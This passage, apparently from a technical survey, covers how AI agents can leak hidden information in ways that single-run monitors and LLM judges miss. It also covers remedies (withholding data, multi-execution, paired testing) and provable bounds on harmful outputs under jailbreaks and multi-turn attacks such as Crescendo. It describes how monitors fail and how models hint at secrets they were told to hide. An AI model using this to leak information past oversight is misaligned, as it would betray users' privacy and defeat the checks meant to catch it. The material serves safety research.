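Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs one action at a time. They tested ten variants of the scenario three times each. Eight models approved every action in all 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of the 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials without a leak. All nine models blocked an openly forbidden transfer of data every time, so they weren't approving everything by default.

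When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. This evidence is limited because the reported results don't include pairs without a leak, so they don't show how often the models would flag a harmless difference. The single-action result is expected from the proof, because no action in either run is wrong by itself.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six existing guard designs, none of which compares runs. They relied on published descriptions and didn't run the software, but the developers of Fides, one of the strongest designs, acknowledge the gap themselves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that labels data and tracks where it goes. Fides can stop an agent from copying a secret into a message, but an observer can still learn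 something from the agent's decisions, such as which tools it calls and in what order. *PACE*, a guard from October 2026, doesn't close the gap either. It uses noninterference for randomised agents as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it.

A live experiment tested a different rule, which limits the total calendar information an agent may disclose. Each disclosure was individually permitted, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. The table shows how many of 60 runs broke the rule.

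| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0 |
| Compares each action with the user's purpose | 20 | 0 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard with a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The rule, like a daily transfer cap, concerns a single run, so a guard with memory can enforce it. The experiment supports giving guards a memory, but it doesn't test whether they need to compare runs.

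### Keeping the reasons away from the offer

The most direct remedy is to withhold the protected information. An ordinary program can turn the calendar into a list of free and busy slots and give the agent only that list. The offer then can't depend on why the user is busy, so nobody needs to monitor for this leak. But the agent also can't use those reasons when they would help, for example when a busy slot is only a lunch that the user would gladly move.

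Withholding is harder when nobody knows in advance what a task will require. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), the model that talks to outsiders can access only part of the user's data. This protected 94% to 98% of the private information, while manipulative requests extracted 50% to 60% of the data from an ordinary agent. But it was less useful than the ordinary agent, scoring 65.5% to 89% on usefulness depending on the model. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer screen. A program on the user's device estimates how sensitive each screen element is and whether the task needs it, then removes elements before a remote model sees them. If the program misjudges an element, the agent either receives a secret or lacks something it needs.

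Fides can also let an agent handle data without reading it. The agent can forward three emails by referring to them by name, while their text stays in a separate store. If the agent needs information from the text, another model can provide it in a restricted format, such as yes or no. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but the possible leak grows with the number of questions, up to 20 bits after 20 answers. With Fides's security rules switched off, these mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

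A second remedy is to block every message to outsiders once the agent has read protected information. This replaces the rule about pairs of runs with a stricter rule about single runs, which a guard with memory can enforce. But the stricter rule is extremely restrictive, since an assistant that has to read the full calendar before proposing a time could never send the proposal. Costa and colleagues decided against enforcing full noninterference in Fides because it would essentially require this kind of blocking.

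### One copy for each level of access

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposes running several copies of a program, one for each level of access. The public copy receives blank values in place of secrets and is the only one that can produce public output. The private copy receives everything but can write only to private channels. In the calendar example, a copy that sees only the free slots would write the offer to colleagues, and a copy that also sees the reasons would write the user's own notes.

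The public output can't depend on secrets because the copy that produces it never receives them. A program that already complied behaves as before, since replacing secrets with blanks doesn't change its public output. Devriese and Piessens prove both claims for simple deterministic programs, but the second only for runs that finish. No single-run monitor can both stop every leak and leave compliant programs' behavior unchanged.

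Each copy needs computing time and memory, so an agent with two levels of access makes roughly twice as many model calls. In Devriese and Piessens' browser experiments, some programs ran faster with several copies because the copies could work in parallel. But Algehed and Flanagan point out in *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) that the number of copies can grow exponentially when access levels combine. If there are ten kinds of secret and recipients may know any combination of them, there are 1,024 possible levels.

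If both copies need the user to confirm something, the private copy waits and reuses the answer that the public copy received, so that the user doesn't have to answer twice.

### Testing pairs before release

Before release, developers can also run the agent many times with the same free slots and different reasons. When this reveals a leak, the evidence is easy to check. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants instructions in an email. In two runs with the same email and different account numbers, each run's outgoing requests contain that run's number.

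A test that finds no leak proves much less than one that finds a leak. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. At least one prompt produced a leak in 30 combinations of model and secret. Testing only 256 randomly chosen prompts from the set would have missed every leak in about 41% of these combinations.

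In principle, a proof could cover every case. Clarkson and Schneider show that a k-safety rule about one system is equivalent to a bad-prefix property of k copies running side by side. An invariant can then establish that property. For a deterministic scheduling assistant, the invariant would be that two copies with the same request and free slots have made the same offers so far. Proving that every step keeps this true is hard because each step is a computation by a large neural network. Feng and Stiller prove that certifying the absence of leaks is co-NP-complete in general, even without randomness, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely.

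A monitor can keep comparing runs after release, but according to *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), it may have to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them, so its memory use and running time keep growing. Two users will also rarely have the same request and the same free slots, so the monitor would usually have to create the second run itself by running the agent again with different reasons, which at least doubles the computation.

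### Whether a well-behaved model is enough

Pandey and colleagues ran a paired test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the free slots fixed while varying the hidden reasons, and found no leak in 80 runs. In all 10 trials of a second test, Sonnet did not follow a planted instruction to forward data, and in all 10 trials of a third, it stayed within a narrow consent rule. With 95% confidence, these results rule out failure rates above 3.7% for the scheduling leak and above 26% for each of the other two tests.

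Their first analysis indicated a leak, but when they read the outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots whatever the reason. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition.

Pandey and colleagues argue that it matters that monitors can't detect the leak even if good models don't leak, because the safety then comes entirely from the model's behaviour, which a single-run monitor can't verify and which may not carry over to the next model. In their live experiment, Qwen3-30B often broke the consent rule while Gemma-4 never did, so behaviour does differ between models, at least for that rule.

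In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 could match a word to the right one of two Sonnet stories 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "violin", for example, Sonnet wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

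When told to avoid everything associated with the secret word, most of the models avoided it in a way that could be detected. For Sonnet, the guesser was then right only 26% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 74% of the time. Short jokes showed no leak, mainly because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. A choice between calendar slots also gives a secret few ways to affect the output, so the lack of a leak from Sonnet there is weak evidence about longer and freer texts.

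*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight commercial models, including Sonnet 4.6. All eight refused direct requests for a secret, but their ordinary replies still contained statistical traces of it. More capable models tended to leak more, so improving capability may not solve the problem.

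## Bounding the chance of a bad output before release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without monitors or guards. Developers who publish weights therefore need to know beforehand how often the model itself gives bad answers. For a fixed prompt, this is the probability that the complete answer violates a stated property. A developer can bound it by sampling answers or by adding up their exact probabilities.

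### Three thousand clean answers

The simplest method is to generate many answers to the prompt and check each one. If the model violates the property with probability p, then n independent answers contain no violation with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so n clean answers show with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.1%.

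This bound doesn't depend on the length T, because each complete answer counts as one draw, no matter how many tokens it has or how its errors depend on one another. There are therefore no per-token guarantees to combine. Each run of an agent also counts as one draw if the tester can reset the environment between runs.

Sampling gives weak bounds for rare harms. A violation rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 bad answers in a million, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million sampled answers with no violations.

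The bound also applies only to the prompts in the test. If a tester draws prompts at random from past requests, the bound limits the average chance of a violation over such requests. A prompt that always causes a violation but makes up only one request in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### Adding up exact probabilities

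Estimates based on sampling don't use the exact probability that a language model gives to every text it could write. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to compute bounds that hold with certainty.

BEAVER, first released in December 2025, builds a tree of possible answers. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. Running the model once on a prefix gives the probabilities of all its next tokens, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of the whole prefix. A checking program decides whether each complete answer satisfies the property. At any moment, the ends of the branches are satisfying answers, violating answers or unresolved prefixes, and their probabilities add up to 1. The chance of a satisfying answer therefore lies between two bounds:

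- lower bound: the total probability of the complete answers that satisfy the property
- upper bound: 1 minus the total probability of everything known to violate it

Suppose a support assistant must not name employees, and a customer asks whom to contact about an invoice. To keep the tree of possible answers small, every answer has two words. The first word is "Ask" with probability 60%, "Call" with 30% and "Try" with 10%.

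| Prefix the model runs on | New complete answers | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | 0% | 100% |
| "Ask" | "Ask billing" 54%, "Ask Maria" 6% | 54% | 94% |
| "Call" | "Call billing" 15%, "Call Maria" 15% | 69% | 79% |
| "Try" | "Try billing" 9%, "Try Maria" 1% | 78% | 78% |

After the third run, we can prove that the assistant names an employee at least 21% of the time. A developer who tolerates at most 10% can stop testing.

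BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved prefix and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Any method that expands one prefix at a time must expand every prefix above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those, so no such method needs fewer model runs. At any length, fewer than 1,000 prefixes can each have a probability above 0.001. With that tolerance, an answer of up to 32 tokens takes at most 32,000 runs, although a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ 32-token sequences.

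With a bad-prefix property, every continuation of a violating prefix is also a violation, so BEAVER can count the prefix's full probability as violating without exploring further. If answers could be longer, "Ask Maria" would be such a prefix. In a small example with shell commands, this saves three of eight model runs and lowers the upper bound from 91% to 83%. It doesn't work for a property such as "the program compiles", because later tokens can complete a program that doesn't compile yet.

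To keep the tree manageable, BEAVER also drops improbable tokens. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if they all led to satisfying answers, so the bounds remain valid.

### Results on five open models

In a November 2026 revision, Wadhwa and colleagues report tests of five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The models had to complete a list of email addresses without giving a real one from a leaked collection, continue C or C++ code without introducing a known type of security flaw, and finish a sentence without toxic language. Answers had at most 16 tokens for the addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, all containing instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

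A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was provably above 10%, and safe if it was provably at most 10%. The baseline samples complete answers and adds the exact probability of each distinct answer to the same two bounds. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B.

| Task and method | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, BEAVER | 157 | 124 | 19 | 20 |
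| Email addresses, sampling | 157 | 119 | 24 | 243 |
| Insecure code, BEAVER | 97 | 57 | 146 | about 1,070 |
| Insecure code, sampling | 95 | 29 | 176 | about 1,770 |
| Toxicity, BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 | 579 |
| Toxicity, sampling | 4 | 64 | 232 | 2,470 |

Across all five models, BEAVER identified 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the baseline on code and 7.6 times as many on toxicity. It took about two minutes per prompt on those tasks.

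The baseline does badly on toxicity because nearly every sampled sentence is different and has a tiny probability, so adding up their probabilities barely moves the bounds. Ordinary statistics would do much better with the same kind of samples. If 10 of 20 sampled answers are toxic, the true rate is above 27% with at least 95% confidence. Generating those 20 answers takes about 640 model runs, roughly what BEAVER used. For violations this frequent, BEAVER's main advantage over ordinary sampling is that its result is certain.

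BEAVER's bounds were tight for email addresses, with an average gap of at most 4.3 percentage points for every model, but much looser on the other tasks. The next table shows the effect of the tolerance for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the code task.

| Tolerance | Average gap between the bounds | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39 points | 219 |
| 0.001 | 25 points | 1,161 |
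| 0.0001 | 15 points | 6,126 |

If this pattern continued, narrowing the gap to one point would take about 100 million runs per prompt. BEAVER therefore can't show that a rare harm is rare on such tasks. By comparison, 3,000 samples without the harm would show with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.1%. The tokens BEAVER dropped had an average total probability of 0.15% for email addresses and about 2% for the other tasks, already above that 0.1%.

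The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, so the results also give bounds for that set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of its email prompts are risky for every model. For code the figure is at least 27%, and for toxicity it ranges from 14% to 90% depending on the model. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but its results support this only for email addresses. The set combines requests with variations on known jailbreaks, so these figures don't cover attacks that are not yet known.

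### Proving that a rare violation is possible

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree only for violations. They first compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm. The search then favours probable prefixes whose activations point in that direction. Each violating prefix it finds adds its exact probability to a proved lower bound on the chance of harm. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer violations, but the bound still holds.

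For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the search generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a violation is at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sampling the same number of tokens produced about a dozen answers without a violation, which gives an upper bound of 26%. The true probability could be anywhere between these figures, so the search shows that a violation is possible but not how often to expect one.

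Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of this search on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with two models. With the same budget per prompt as BEAVER, the search identified 51 risky cases out of 200, while BEAVER identified 92. The search can't prove a prompt safe because it computes no upper bound on harm.

### A tree cut to the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, which also builds a tree of prefixes. Users write queries in a temporal logic called PCTL to get the probability that something eventually happens or always holds, such as the chance that a text about a sports player uses mostly male terms at some point in its first five tokens.

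PCTL can also express properties of the whole tree. For example, "after every prefix, the model has at least a 50% chance of returning to the topic" depends on continuations that the model didn't write, so no program can check it by reading a single answer. But Gross and colleagues tested only simple "eventually" and "always" properties. A program can check those on a complete answer of limited length, so BEAVER could handle them too.

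After each prefix, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 80%, or until it has kept a maximum number such as 15. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state and doesn't explore the dropped branches. It then computes the exact chance of eventually reaching a bad text in the reduced tree. Since this leaves out any bad texts in the dropped branches, the reported chance can be lower than the full model's but never higher.

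The error can be large because the cuts compound with each token. With an 80% threshold, the tree may cover only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability after five tokens, and less if the maximum number of tokens applies first. For Mistral-7B, LLMChecker reported a 3.65% chance of mostly male terms, but the cut alone would allow a true value of about 70%. Adding the probability of the end states to the result would give a valid upper bound, much as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops.

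The calculation for five tokens of text from Mistral-7B involved about 255,000 states and took 13 hours. On the same question, Gross and colleagues reported a chance of zero for Gemma-7B, from a tree with 94 states. That zero doesn't rule out such texts in the part of the tree they cut.

### Prompts with a few changed tokens

All these bounds apply to prompts exactly as written, but an attacker can change the wording. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved limits on what such changes can achieve against a detector that flags harmful prompts.

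The detector reads many noisy copies of the prompt, in which each token has been hidden independently with probability m. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. With probability m^d, the noise hides all d of them, and the noisy copy then looks the same as it would have without the attack. Even if the attack fools the detector on every other copy,

share flagged after the attack ≥ share flagged before − (1 − m^d)

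With m = 10% and two changed tokens, m^d is 1%. If the detector flags 99.9% of the copies before the attack, it still flags at least 0.9% afterwards. The system must therefore raise the alarm even when the detector flags only a small share of copies. Chen and colleagues set this threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. They used a million copies of each prompt to estimate the share flagged before the attack precisely enough.

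On 50 harmful prompts, the certificate covered an average of two changed tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and one with the small model Vicuna-7B. Raising the alarm threshold to 10% reduced the average to zero in the configurations the researchers checked. This follows from the formula, since the noise hides even a single changed token only 10% of the time. The low threshold also makes false alarms on harmless prompts more likely. The researchers chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts but didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

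Two tokens is close to the most that makes sense for these short requests, because by the researchers' count, changing about three tokens was enough on average to remove the harmful meaning. But the attacks in their other experiments append 20 tokens. A separate test designed for such attacks used more noise and a padded prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the certificate in that test covered about 6.6 replaced tokens.

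The certificate covers only the detector's decision about the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the model's answer in the same way, but say this may remain difficult in practice.

### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the attacker can read each reply before writing the next message. If the model stays safe with probability at least p at each turn, whatever the attacker does, then by LeCun's formula it stays safe for all T turns with probability at least p^T. No better bound is possible without further assumptions.

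Liu, Chong and colleagues try to improve on p^T by grouping similar conversations (*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, 2026). They convert each conversation so far into a list of numbers and sort these lists into four clusters. They estimate how reliably the model stays safe within each cluster and when the conversation moves between clusters, and compute the worst path. A conversation that mostly stays in reliable clusters gets a better bound than it would if every turn were assumed to be the worst case.

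The last column of the table shows how often the models stayed safe against Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

| Model and number of turns | Bound from p^T | Bound from clusters | Measured against Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B, 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
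| Llama 2 7B, 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change up to five characters in each of a set of reference messages. Crescendo changes the meaning of the messages, so the last column is a comparison and not a test of the guarantee.

The bounds also rely on estimates from 100 samples per cluster, so they are less certain than the word "certified" suggests. Even if all 100 samples are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per turn, and at that rate 46% of 20-turn conversations would contain a failure.

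Liu and colleagues define a second probability, q, that a turn leaves the conversation both safe and not much closer to becoming unsafe. A more basic problem with this part of the theory is that q can't be larger than p, because every turn that meets the condition for q is also safe. Their argument that the bound q^T beats p^T when q is larger than p therefore never applies. Their estimates for Llama 2, 0.79 for q and 0.78 for p, presumably differ because of sampling error.

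A developer can avoid multiplying probabilities over turns by sampling complete conversations against a fixed attack and applying the 3/n rule. Wadhwa and colleagues cite work from 2025 that uses sampling to certify the risks of conversations and of agents' tool choices. *Conf-Guard* (2026) is instead a run-time check that aims to halt a live conversation in time with a chosen probability.

### Longer answers and other settings

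BEAVER's answers had at most 32 tokens, and longer ones are much harder to resolve. Even if the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, every prefix of 66 or more tokens has a probability below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never resolve a complete answer that long. It could still prove the prompt risky by finding early violations, but could prove it safe only if most answers were shorter.

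This problem appears even within 32 tokens when a model can say the same thing in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested reasoning models on the toxicity task by sampling the reasoning and bounding only the answer after it. In 301 cases, one Qwen3 model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove only one of the 301 resulting answers safe. Each wording of a refusal was too improbable for BEAVER to resolve.

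The bounds also depend on the decoding settings. BEAVER's results are for temperature 1, and changing the temperature changes every probability in the tree. For one prompt and one Llama model, Nazeri and colleagues proved that the chance of harm is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1 and at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2. Both are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may differ less.

All these tree methods need the model's next-token distributions, so outsiders can't use them if the provider hides those distributions. They also need a program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. For toxicity, BEAVER used a classifier and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a violation, so its proofs are about the classifier's scores. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising that threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the number of risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B from 251 to 242. Such a test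 would not reveal mistakes that the classifier makes at every threshold.

Comparing the bounds for two prompts could check a relational property, which a program that reads one answer at a time can't do. Suppose the scheduling assistant offers slot 11 with a probability between 49% and 51% when the hidden reason for the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and between 58% and 61% when it is an interview. The ranges don't overlap, so the hidden reason provably affects the offer. An offer is short enough for such a tree to be practical, but the comparison would cover only those two calendars.
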